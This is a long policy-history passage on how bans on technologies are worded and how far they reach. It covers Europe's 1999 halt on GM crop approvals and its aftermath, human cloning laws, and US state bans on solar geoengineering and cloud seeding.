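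Miller opposes such rules and thinks Monsanto wanted them to keep out smaller competitors. Mother Jones' *Paid Protection* (1997) describes a later episode that supports him. In 1995, Republican congressman James Walsh tried to stop the EPA from regulating Bt plants. Monsanto's lobbyists called his office several times a day to object, according to a congressional aide, and threatened to bring environmentalists into the fight. Smaller companies took Walsh's side.

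The industry disputed Miller's account. In *BIO Responds To Miller*, Carl Feldbaum, who led the industry's trade association, called an earlier article by Miller "replete with half-truths" and said that the EPA planned to regulate only certain pesticidal substances in plants, not whole plants. A company may also have a more respectable reason to want regulation, since government approval can reassure customers who don't trust the company.

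Miller blamed the industry's strategy for the public's later fear of GM food. His argument is a version of the idea that developers bring restrictions on themselves by implying that there is something to worry about. But the companies lobbied in Washington, and the strongest opposition came from Europe, where presumably few people had heard of the lobbying.

### A European law triggered by the technique

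In 1990, European governments adopted a directive that required official approval before anyone released or sold a GM organism. It defined these organisms by how they were made, as organisms whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not happen through natural mating or recombination. The directive exempted mutagenesis, an older technique in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants. Breeders therefore needed approval for a barley plant with one added gene but not for one with a large number of random mutations.

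In *Tales of Woe*, Miller (2019) blames this approach on the scientists who warned about recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, none of whom worked in agriculture or food science. Their concerns led to American research guidelines that applied only to the new technique, and Miller argues that regulators around the world have followed that precedent. This is probably the best argument that scientists' warnings made Europe's rules too broad. Its weakness is that the United States heard the same warnings first and had largely moved away from regulating the technique by 1986.

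The directive also wasn't a ban. European authorities had approved 18 GM products under it by October 1998, when the approvals stopped.

### Mad cow disease and unlabelled soybeans

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle through feed made from dead animals. Ministers insisted for years that British beef was safe. In May 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that ten young people had a new form of a deadly brain disease and that BSE was the most likely cause. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and that the public had felt betrayed.

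Two weeks after the announcement, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, approved imports of Roundup Ready soybeans. The first cargoes arrived that autumn. GM beans were only about 2% of the American crop, but traders had mixed them with the rest, and Monsanto had decided not to separate them because it thought doing so would be uneconomical and beyond its control. Food companies use soy in bread, chocolate, margarine and many other products. No law required a label, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the new beans.

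Another GM food sold well in Britain at the same time. In February 1996, two supermarket chains introduced a purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. They sold about 1.8 million cans in the next three years. This early success suggests that many people objected less to genetic modification than to being given no choice and no benefit. However, people who choose a labelled product are not typical shoppers, and the chains dropped the purée in 1999 as opinion turned.

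BSE made official reassurance much less convincing. In the earlier example, the listener learned nothing from a developer's reassurance if the developer would have given it whether or not the product was safe. After 1996, many Europeans had good reason to think the same of their governments' reassurances. *The Pharmageddon Riddle* (Specter, 2000), a *New Yorker* article about Monsanto, describes a continent still recovering from the shock when the company tried to introduce its products.

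Still, BSE can't be the whole explanation. Britain had by far the most cases and a fierce public argument about GM food, but its government was not among those that organized the halt in approvals.

### Pusztai, campaigners and supermarkets

Some Europeans resisted GM crops before any scientist gave a prominent warning. Austria and Luxembourg banned a Bt maize in early 1997, soon after the Commission approved it. That April, more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming.

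In March 1998, an American cottonseed company and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) received a patent on a way to make plants produce sterile seeds. A Canadian campaign group called the technique the Terminator. Two months after the patent, Monsanto offered $1.9 billion for the cottonseed company. Campaigners said that sterile seeds threatened more than a billion poor people who relied on seed saved from earlier harvests. Specter notes that the technique could also have kept modified genes from spreading to other plants. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* mentions this possible use too, but says companies promoted the technique mainly to protect their intellectual property. People came to see a possible safety feature as a threat because of who would control it.

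The best-known scientific warning came in August 1998 from Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland. He was testing potatoes with an added snowdrop gene that makes an insect-killing protein. He said on television that rats fed the potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems, and that he would not eat such food himself. The institute suspended him within days and made him retire. In February 1999, about twenty scientists publicly defended him, and British newspapers covered the controversy heavily for weeks.

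His experiments could not support his conclusion. The rats ate GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the snowdrop protein added, usually in groups of six. The GM potatoes differed from the ordinary ones in protein and other nutrients, so something other than the added gene might have caused any differences between the groups. Raw potato is also a poor diet for rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in June 1999 and found its design, execution and analysis flawed. That October, *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published the part of the work that reported changes in the rats' guts, along with criticism.

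Pusztai worked for a research institute and had expected the potatoes to pass, so his warning came from someone much closer to the technology than Greenpeace. The institute's treatment of him also made people wonder what it was hiding. The affair clearly worsened the dispute in Britain, but it can't have started the European resistance, because the Austrian ban and petition came more than a year earlier.

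Food retailers and manufacturers reacted faster than governments. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own brand in May 1998. Most of the large British supermarkets, and then Unilever and Nestlé in Britain, announced similar plans in spring 1999. They had reason to do this even if they didn't believe the food was dangerous. Shoppers who get nothing from a GM ingredient have no reason to accept even a tiny risk from it if another product costs the same, and supermarkets have no reason to argue with them. Daniel Vasella, who ran the Swiss company Novartis, gave Specter much the same explanation for taking GM ingredients out of its Gerber baby food, even though Novartis itself sold GM crops.

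### How Monsanto spoke to Europeans

Monsanto spent about £1 million on advertisements in British newspapers in the summer of 1998. In them, the company said that GM food was safe and could help feed future generations. It also gave the contact details of critics, including Greenpeace, and invited readers to hear all sides. Britain's advertising regulator later ruled that some of the claims were misleading.

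The promise about hunger didn't match what Monsanto was selling. Its first GM seeds were designed to sell more of its weedkiller, Roundup, according to a news article republished by IATP, an American farm policy institute. Michael Lipton, an economist who supported the technology, told Specter that people might not have seen the point of electricity either if its first two products had been the electric chair and the cattle prod. The republished article also describes Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, as having no clear plan for winning public acceptance.

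In the summer of 1999, Monsanto's directors met privately with Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, in what Vidal (1999) describes as a turning point for the company. Conway urged it to give up sterile seeds, and in October it promised not to sell them. That month, Shapiro told a Greenpeace conference by video that people had seen Monsanto's confidence as condescension or arrogance, and that "too often we forgot to listen". He apologized only for the company's manner and still did not say that the crops were risky. The European halt was already in place by then, so nobody can tell from this case whether greater openness at the start would have prevented it.

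### How five governments stopped approvals without a law

Under the 1990 directive, a company applied to the regulator of one country. If that regulator favored approval, the other governments could object, and they usually did. The Commission then proposed a decision to a committee of national officials. If the committee did not support it, the proposal went to the governments' ministers. The 15 governments had 87 votes in total, with more for the larger countries, and a proposal needed 62 to pass.

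On June 24–25, 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would work to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Their votes were enough:

3 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 2 = 30

That left 57, five short of what an approval required. Seven more governments promised to be extremely cautious.

This explains why ministers could not approve anything, but not why the Commission did not act without them. Ministers could not easily reject anything either, and if they reached no decision within three months, the directive required the Commission to adopt its own proposal. The Commission had done so with the Bt maize, over the objections of most governments, which led to national bans. It now left applications pending instead of approving them without ministers' support. A single country could also stop a product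 at the end of the process, as France did by withholding its final consent for two kinds of oilseed rape that the Commission had approved.

The halt was therefore a de facto moratorium. It had no text, so applicants had no decision to challenge and no legal end date to wait for. The five governments, at least, had publicly stated a condition for ending it. The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004 and required a label on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM. In May, after ministers again failed to agree, the Commission approved a Bt sweet corn on its own.

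### What the WTO panel decided

The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the WTO in 2003, and a WTO panel reported in September 2006. The panel held that the general moratorium had broken trade rules by causing "undue delay" in handling applications. It found such delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

The WTO panel also ruled against nine bans that six countries had placed on products the EU had already approved. It decided that the bans did not rest on a proper risk assessment. The WTO agreement's exception for provisional measures did not cover them, because the EU's own scientific committees had enough evidence to assess the products. Those committees had found no reason for the bans.

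People on both sides have overstated this ruling. The panel objected to the EU's delays in approving GM crops and foods. It did not decide whether GM food is safe, whether it is equivalent to other food, or whether the EU may require approval before sale. The ruling had little effect on the countries that most opposed the crops. In 2009, EU ministers voted by a large majority to let Austria and Hungary keep their bans.

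### Why the United States had no halt

In 1986, the Reagan administration divided responsibility for biotechnology among three existing agencies under existing laws. The USDA would handle threats to other plants, the EPA pesticides, and the FDA food. The agencies shared the premise that the process of genetic engineering itself poses no unique risks, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Issues in the Regulation of Genetically Engineered Plants and Animals*. Under a 1992 update, agencies were to regulate only risks that were "real and significant rather than hypothetical or remote", according to Wolt and Wolf's *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* (2018). The FDA decided that year that most GM foods needed no formal approval before sale, and its safety consultations with developers remained voluntary.

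This approach is usually called product-based because it focuses on what a plant does, but in practice the technique used to make the plant still mattered. In 2011, the USDA told Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, that it had no authority over a new weedkiller-resistant bluegrass. The department's power came from a law on plant pests, as Peck (2013) explains in *Does Regulation Chill Democratic Deliberation?*. Earlier developers had used plant pests, such as bacteria and viruses, to carry genes into plants, but Scotts had used a "gene gun", which shoots DNA-coated particles into cells. A plant with the same resistance would have needed review if the company had used a bacterium. Relying on technique can therefore make American rules too narrow, just as it can make European rules too broad.

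A 1987 government survey that Peck cites suggests that Americans did not simply trust their regulators more than Europeans did. About 77% of Americans agreed that the potential danger from altered cells and microbes was so great that strict regulations were necessary. If a federal agency called an organism safe and a national environmental group called it risky, 63% said they would believe the environmental group and 26% the agency.

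They had no opportunity to stop anything. The White House asked for comments on its draft framework at the end of 1984 and received 79. In contrast, a biotechnology industry representative told Congress that he had seen a draft of the EPA's guidelines before the final version came out. Peck argues that regulating early, under old laws, may have discouraged a public debate that could have led to new ones, though she acknowledges that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. The United States also had no equivalent of the five governments, since no group of states could block a federal approval. Vogel, in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, gives more weight to how the politics of risk had changed in Europe.

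### The right to refuse on grounds other than safety

Europe resumed approving GM crops for import in 2004 and now feeds its livestock large amounts of GM soy. But it has approved only one for growing since 1998, a starch potato in 2010, which its developer withdrew two years later. In February 2014, 19 of 28 EU governments voted against a type of Bt maize whose developer had first applied for approval in 2001. They fell short of the majority needed to reject it, but the Commission never approved it.

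A 2015 law offered a way out of this stalemate by letting each country ban the cultivation of a crop that the EU had approved, for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. A country no longer had to claim that the crop was dangerous. By October 2015, 17 countries had opted out across their territory, as had Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. One kind of Bt maize is still legal to grow elsewhere in the EU, and farmers in Spain grow most of it.

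These opt-outs are broad, but they at least let governments state their real reasons. Governments that disliked industrial agriculture had spent years presenting their objections as doubts about toxicity, and the WTO panel had rejected those doubts. The arrangement also let Spain go ahead, whereas the 1999 halt would have blocked a new crop there.

### Gene editing and the 2026 regulation

In 2012, scientists described CRISPR, a tool that can change DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. A plant edited this way may be identical to one that breeders could have found by chance. A French farmers' union and other groups asked the courts whether the old law applied to such plants. In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did, because the law's exemption for mutagenesis covered only techniques with a long safety record, such as radiation.

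Many plant scientists thought this made no sense, because radiation causes many unplanned mutations in a plant's DNA and CRISPR causes few. But legislators had written the law to regulate organisms by the technique used to make them, and the court had to decide how much an exemption dating from 1990 should cover. It reasoned that exempting new methods would undermine the law's aim of preventing harm.

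On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted a regulation on what it calls new genomic techniques. It covers plants made by editing their own DNA or adding genes from plants they could breed with. The regulation sorts them into two categories, according to European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026):

- Category 1 plants have only a limited number and type of changes, which could have occurred through conventional breeding. They escape most of the old rules once regulators have verified their status. Companies must label the seed and list the variety in a public database.
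- Category 2 plants have more extensive or complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, approval, tracing and labels, and countries may ban their cultivation.

EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) describes this as a shift in focus from how a plant was made to its genetic makeup. The plant's intended use also matters under the law. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide can't be in category 1, however small the change. That exclusion addresses complaints about chemical-intensive farming, but it makes little sense as a rule about the dangers of gene editing.

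The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but applies only from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules, according to the European Commission. In late 2026, the Commission was preparing the detailed rules it needs to verify category 1 plants. The reform also leaves edited farm animals and microorganisms without a new route to approval, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. The 1990 definition has had a much longer effect than the 1999 halt, and it took eight years to change after the court showed how broadly it applied.

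### Kenya and the Séralini study

In September 2012, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a study of 200 rats in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. For two years, treated rats ate diets containing a Roundup-tolerant maize called NK603, the same maize sprayed with Roundup, or ordinary maize with Roundup in their drinking water. Each treatment had three doses, so each sex had nine treated groups and one control group, with ten rats per group. They reported that treated females died sooner and had more breast tumors than the controls, and that treated males had more liver damage. Photographs of rats with large tumors appeared around the world. Reporters who saw the study early had to promise not to consult other scientists before publication.

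The main problem was the size of the groups. The rats belonged to a strain that often develops tumors in old age whatever it eats, and international guidelines for cancer studies recommend at least 50 animals of each sex per group. Suppose that half of all such rats get tumors without any treatment. In a group of ten, the chance of seven or more tumors is about 17%. The chance that at least one of nine harmless treatments produces a group that bad is:

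1 − (1 − 0.172)⁹ ≈ 0.82

With 50 rats per group, the chance that at least one of the nine groups would show a rate of 70% or more falls to about 3%. The results also showed no consistent relationship with dose, and some groups that ate more of the maize did better than groups that ate less. The European Food Safety Authority rejected the study's conclusions within weeks.

The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but said the results were inconclusive. Séralini's supporters objected that inconclusive results are not a normal reason for retraction and that the journal had recently appointed a former Monsanto scientist as an editor. Another journal republished the study in 2014. A later EU-funded project fed NK603 to groups of 50 rats of each sex for two years and found no harmful effects.

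Long before this, in November 2012, Kenya's cabinet cited the study and banned imports of GM food until there was enough evidence that it was safe. The cabinet bypassed a narrower existing law, under which the National Biosafety Authority was to review GM products case by case. The study's warning seems to have triggered the ban within about two months. But the warning came from a prominent critic of GM food, and the study led to no such ban in most of the countries where people read about it.

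Kenya's ban lasted almost nine years after the retraction, partly because officials could always say that the evidence of safety was not yet sufficient to meet its condition. William Ruto's new government lifted it in October 2022, during the country's worst drought in four decades. Opponents went to court, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal again suspended imports and cultivation until it could hear the case.

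### Overreaction, or an answer to a different question

Miller thinks governments have burdened a safe technology for no good reason. He cites a 2016 review by the US National Academies, which found no evidence that GM foods were riskier to human health than their non-GM counterparts, and no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems. The Academies did consider weedkiller-resistant weeds a serious problem for farmers. But those weeds come from relying heavily on one weedkiller, and crops bred by older methods to tolerate a weedkiller can have the same effect.

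If the European halt was a safety measure, it was clearly overbroad. The EU already had a system for examining each crop, and its scientific committees had supported many of the applications that governments left waiting. The hazard also seems to have been rare. In the earlier example of 100 projects, a ban did more harm than having no rule when only one project was hazardous.

But many opponents objected mainly on grounds other than safety. *Biotechnology in China* identifies four groups behind the European opposition, concerned with food quality, the environment, the ethics of altering nature, and the power of multinational companies. Lord Melchett, who led Greenpeace's British campaign, told Specter he was terrified by the idea that people had no choice about using GM food, an objection that more rat studies would not have addressed.

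Of these concerns, the halt served consent best. The five governments asked for labels and tracing and got both, and import approvals resumed the next month. A rule requiring labels from the first shipment in 1996 would have been much narrower than the halt. The tomato purée suggests that such a rule might also have prevented some of the anger, but Monsanto's refusal to separate its soybeans would have made it hard to enforce.

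The halt was a poor way to limit corporate power, and strict approval rules may even increase it. Miller cites an industry survey that put the average cost of regulatory testing and registration at $35.1 million for each new GM trait. Suppose a trait earns its developer $5 an acre each year. On 10 million acres of corn, the developer would recover that cost in about eight months. On 50,000 acres of a specialty vegetable, it would take 140 years. Only large companies selling to growers of major crops can afford to comply with such rules, and Monsanto's critics said the company lobbied for regulation to get that advantage. Patent and competition law would have been more direct ways to limit corporate power.

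The 2026 regulation deals with some of these concerns separately. It requires applicants for category 1 status to declare relevant patents and sets up a voluntary code on fair licensing. Parliament rejected last-minute amendments on patents (Bosse, 2026, *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*). Critics in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) say the vote failed farmers, breeders and consumers. The regulation does more to protect farmers' consent than shoppers', because category 1 seed will carry a label but the food made from it will not. Shoppers who object to gene editing for reasons other than safety will mostly have to buy organic food, in which the regulation forbids gene editing.

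## How the wording of a ban decides its reach

The EU's law on GM crops regulated a technique, so it later covered gene-edited plants that nobody had in mind in 1990. Lawmakers faced a similar choice of wording with human cloning and solar geoengineering. In each case, the main fear was of a single act, either the birth of a cloned child or a large-scale attempt to dim the sun. Lawmakers' proposals differed greatly in what else they would prohibit.

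### Two uses of one cloning technique

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They had removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from a grown ewe's udder, and placed the resulting embryo in another sheep. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 fused eggs.

In humans, the same technique could serve two purposes. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a woman's womb to produce a child. In research cloning, scientists grow the embryo outside the womb for about five days and then destroy it to obtain stem cells, which can turn into any tissue and would match the person who supplied the original cell.

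Ian Wilmut, who led the Dolly team, opposed reproductive cloning from the start. In a 2001 *Science* article, "Don't Clone Humans!", he and the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch pointed out that most cloned animals died before birth or soon after. In June 1997, an American advisory commission had already recommended a federal ban that matched this concern. It would prohibit creating a child by cloning, and it would have an expiry date so that Congress had to review it within three to five years.

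### Britain's narrow ban

Britain had regulated embryos since 1990. Anyone who creates or keeps a human embryo outside the body needs a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which inspects clinics and laboratories. Nobody may keep an embryo for more than 14 days or after the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that shows where the body will form, and after it appears an embryo can usually no longer split into twins. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had proposed the limit in 1984. An inspector can check whether a laboratory has kept to the limit, even though people can reasonably disagree about the number of days.

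In early 2001, Parliament let the HFEA license embryo research into serious diseases, which was meant to include research cloning. But the 1990 act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilization. An anti-abortion group took the government to court, and in November a judge agreed that the act did not cover cloned embryos. This left cloning unregulated, and an Italian fertility doctor talked of coming to Britain to clone a baby.

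Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The act did not restrict research. Higher courts then overruled the judge, bringing cloned embryos back under the HFEA's control. In 2004 the HFEA licensed a team in Newcastle to create them.

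The 14-day limit barely restricted researchers for decades because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016, two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2024, the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days.

### The American bills

In July 2001, the US House of Representatives voted 265–162 to ban cloning for both reproduction and research. The bill covered producing a cloned organism "at any stage of development", so a scientist who made a single-celled cloned embryo could have gone to prison for ten years. It also banned imports of any product derived from a cloned embryo, which could have made it a crime for a patient to bring home such a medicine from abroad. The House rejected a substitute that would have banned only reproductive cloning and expired after ten years.

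The Senate deadlocked in 2002 because some senators wanted the House's ban and others wanted to protect research, and neither side had the 60 votes it needed. The House passed a similar bill in 2003, and the Senate deadlocked again. Almost everyone in Congress opposed reproductive cloning, but no federal law against it passed because supporters of the broad ban would not accept a narrow one.

They had two main arguments. The first was that it is wrong to create human embryos in order to destroy them. For people who believe this, research cloning is itself a harm, and a ban that covers it is not overbroad. The second was that a narrower ban would be hard to enforce, because once laboratories had cloned embryos, a doctor could implant one in private, and no government would force the woman to end her pregnancy. This resembles Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that a crude ban can be better than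 a refined rule that nobody can police.

The enforcement argument was much weaker in Britain, where the narrow ban was more workable because the HFEA already knew which laboratories had embryos and could inspect their records. The United States had no equivalent agency, so Congress would have had to create one or trust fertility clinics.

Britain's fertility regulator probably didn't make people want a narrow cloning ban. Parliament had already accepted embryo research in 1990, which may explain both the regulator and the narrow ban passed in 2001. Canada's 2004 law also created a fertility regulator, but it banned cloning for both reproduction and research.

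Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 prohibits creating an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus or any person, living or dead. It also prohibits creating an embryo for any purpose except pregnancy. The act passed more than five years before Dolly was born, so it can't have been a response to Wilmut's warnings. Its wording is blunt partly because the federal parliament could pass criminal laws but did not yet have general power to regulate reproductive medicine. Similarly, California could refuse new nuclear reactors but not set safety standards for them.

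In 2013, scientists in Oregon became the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos, work that the House bill would have made a crime. By then biologists could turn ordinary skin cells into very similar stem cells without using embryos, so a ban would have harmed medicine less than many scientists had feared in 2001.

### Scientists' caution about dimming the sun

The best-studied form of solar geoengineering would spread fine reflective particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by roughly 0.5°C for about two years, according to *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, a paper by legal scholars Hester and Segall (2026).

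Scientists were wary of the idea from the beginning. Before 2006, they published only one or two papers a year on it, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). In 2006, Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that it might be worth studying in case countries failed to cut their emissions. Later researchers warned that the particles could shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer, and that stopping suddenly would cause very rapid warming. Many also feared that governments would use the prospect of a cheap fix as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

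In 2010, the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding decision that *Bipartisan Backlash Against Geoengineering and Carbon Removal in the United States* (McBride, 2025) calls the first large-scale moratorium on geoengineering. The United States is not a member of the convention. The moratorium exempted small, controlled scientific studies and was to last until there was an adequate scientific basis for going ahead.

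Harvard University's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. In 2021, the team wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Indigenous Sámi people objected, and the project's own advisory committee recommended waiting. Harvard cancelled the project in March 2024.

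No law had prevented stratospheric experiments up to 2023. AI Impacts attributes the lack of them to opposition from most climate scientists, which discouraged funders, and to campaigns against particular tests. Scientists' caution therefore held back research in their own field for more than a decade before any American state passed a ban.

### The Make Sunsets balloons

Make Sunsets, a two-person American startup, launched balloons containing sulfur dioxide over Baja California in 2022 and offered to sell "cooling credits". ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, says in *Mexico sets a global precautionary example by stopping solar geoengineering experiments* (2023) that the company had no permits and no consent from local Indigenous people. The Government of Mexico's *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023) notes that the company also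 did not monitor or recover the balloons, so it did not know what effects they had.

That press release, issued within weeks of the news, announced that Mexico would prohibit such experiments. The launches clearly triggered the decision, as Biermann (2023) also concludes in *Mexico Bans Solar Geoengineering Experiments*. The company had gone ahead without asking and had not warned anyone of a danger.

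The balloons themselves could not have affected the climate. The company's next flights were to carry at most 500 grams of sulfur dioxide, and Pinatubo released about 15 million tons. Matching the eruption would take about 30 billion balloons:

15,000,000,000,000 g ÷ 500 g = 30,000,000,000

A weight limit could easily have separated the two, but it would not have addressed Mexico's complaint that a foreign company had used its territory without permission.

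### What the American state laws cover

Tennessee passed the first state ban in April 2024. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 709* (2024) prohibits the intentional release of any substance or apparatus into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Florida and Louisiana adopted nearly the same wording in 2025. These laws cover much more than a large-scale attempt to dim the sun:

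- They ban cloud seeding, in which operators release particles such as silver iodide to get more rain or snow from existing clouds. People have done this since the 1940s, and at least nine states had active programs in 2024.
- They ban outdoor experiments of any size, including releases too small to have a measurable effect on the climate.
- They ban most attempts to clear fog with chemicals. Florida's old law had allowed emergency licenses for this.

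Read literally, Florida's wording covers a restaurant that sprays mist to cool its terrace, though no prosecutor is likely to read it that way. The three laws that passed cover only releases into the air, so they would not apply to a researcher running a climate model. Hester and Segall warn that ban bills could, which may be true of some.

The words "express purpose" also exempt much larger releases. The ban covers someone who releases a few grams of sulfur dioxide to cool the planet, but not a power station that emits tons of it, because those emissions are not intended to change the weather.

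Florida already had a narrower rule. Since 1957 it had required a license, insurance and public notice for weather modification, and nobody had applied for a license in the previous ten years, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) repealed that rule, made violations a felony with up to five years in prison, and removed a state agency's authority to study weather modification. Louisiana also repealed a licensing law, according to the official summary of the Louisiana Legislature's *SB 46* (2025).

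Tennessee's attorney general advised in an opinion, reproduced in Ezel's *TN Opinion No. 25-06* (2025), that the state could probably enforce its geoengineering ban against activities on the ground. But federal law might block enforcement against releases from aircraft in flight, the usual proposal for spreading particles in the stratosphere. The ban may therefore be easier to enforce against ground-based cloud seeding than against stratospheric geoengineering.

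### Warnings, a startup and "chemtrails"

Scientists' warnings gave lawmakers a justification. Tennessee lawmakers wrote in their law's preamble that the risks of large-scale geoengineering are "not well understood", and the Florida Senate's staff cited studies of possible side effects. But scientists had been giving such warnings for well over a decade before any state passed a ban, and their worries about the stratosphere don't explain why the laws cover cloud seeding.

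Make Sunsets probably helped draw lawmakers' attention to the subject, since the wave of state bills began in 2023. Florida's sponsor, Ileana Garcia, spoke of "a lot of unauthorized activity" that nobody regulated, according to The Daily Climate's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments*. However, weather modification without a license was already illegal in Florida. Tennessee's preamble says that the federal government may conduct experiments, probably a reference to a 2023 White House research plan, and doesn't mention startups. The plan did not endorse using the technology, but lawmakers could take its existence as a sign that spraying was coming.

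The belief in "chemtrails" best explains the wording of the laws. According to Hester and Segall, about 10% of Americans believe that the white trails behind aircraft contain toxic chemicals sprayed on purpose. There is no evidence for this, and the trails are mostly ice. Someone who thinks a secret spraying program is already under way would see little point in requiring permits, because the people running it would not apply for them. They would want a ban and a way to catch violators. Florida's law includes an online form for reporting suspicious activity and requires airports to report aircraft with suitable equipment.

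Louisiana provides the clearest evidence. News From The States reports that Mike Fesi, the senator who sponsored the state's ban, said he believed sulfur dioxide was among the chemicals being sprayed. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026), an amendment he also sponsored, extends the ban to releases made "by the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine". Ordinary flights remain legal because they aren't meant to change the weather, so the new wording matters mainly to people who think some flights are. The federal Clean Air Act also generally prevents states from setting their own limits on aircraft emissions.

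Despite this belief, most bills have not passed. Legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills since 2023, by Hester and Segall's count, but only three states have enacted bans. In 2026, only one of 70 ban bills became law, apparently Louisiana's amendment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*. None of the three states with bans was among the nine with active cloud-seeding programs. A government can easily give up something that nobody there is using, as Kolb found with countries that had not yet built reactors.

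The three laws are broader than needed to protect against large-scale geoengineering, since two of the states already had licensing systems they could have tightened. The practical harm seems small so far, but it could grow if researchers want to run outdoor tests in these states or if a drought makes cloud seeding attractive.

A surprise test doesn't always lead to a ban. In 2024, the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to stop researchers from spraying sea-salt particles for a cloud-brightening study they had started without telling the council in advance. But when a company called Rainmaker surprised residents of Homer, Alaska, with cloud-seeding tests in the summer of 2026, the local government, the Kenai Peninsula Borough, responded in October by requiring permits (Federation of American Scientists, *Climate Permitting Works*, 2026). Applicants must describe the chemicals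 they will use, the quantities, and how often and how long they will fly (O'Hara, *Kenai Peninsula Borough Assembly enacts weather modification permit process*, 2026). The Federation calls this a world first, but it is much like the system Florida had just repealed.

Other narrow drafts were available. Arizona's *Senate Bill 1432* (2025) would have banned releases only for solar radiation management, another name for solar geoengineering. Hester and Segall propose requiring a permit only for releases into the stratosphere above a set quantity, which would exempt small experiments and cloud seeding.

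### Drafting choices that widen a ban

Four choices account for most of the extra breadth in these laws and bills:

1. Drafters define the activity by its method instead of its harm. The House cloning bill applied to a laboratory technique whether or not anyone meant to create a child. A method is often easier to identify than a harm, but a definition based on one can also be too narrow, as Britain's 1990 act was when it missed cloned embryos.

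2. Drafters restrict what something can do instead of how people use it. Florida airports must report aircraft with parts that "may be used" to release substances that change the weather, which could include a crop duster. Britain's cloning act instead waited for a particular use, placing the embryo in a woman. A rule based on capability makes more sense when the harmful use is quick, hidden or impossible to reverse.

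3. Drafters ban an early step because it could lead to a dangerous one. Supporters of the House bill feared that research cloning would lead to cloned babies, and the US superintelligence bill of 2026 similarly covers "precursor" traits. Suppose that a harmful use is four steps beyond a first experiment and that half of the projects at each step go on to the next. Only one first experiment in 16 then leads to harm (0.5⁴ = 1/16), so banning first experiments stops 15 harmless projects for every harmful one. That may still be worthwhile if nobody can stop the later steps.

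4. Drafters leave out an end condition. The three state laws on weather modification have no expiry date and don't say what evidence would justify lifting them, so they stay in force unless legislators act. The American commission's 1997 proposal would have forced Congress to look again at cloning within five years. A vague condition such as "until it is proven safe" may not help much, as Kenya's ban on GM imports showed.

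## What separated bans from targeted rules across the cases

Comparing cases might explain why British and American legislators worded their cloning proposals so differently, although the drafting choices behind a broad ban don't. Three more technologies help to balance the cases so far, most of which ended in some kind of halt. Countries worldwide phased out chlorofluorocarbons but allowed exceptions, nobody imposed the moratorium on nanotechnology that campaigners wanted, and several governments that banned official use of facial recognition later changed their minds.

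### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. They called for a ban on CFCs in hairspray, deodorant and similar products, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

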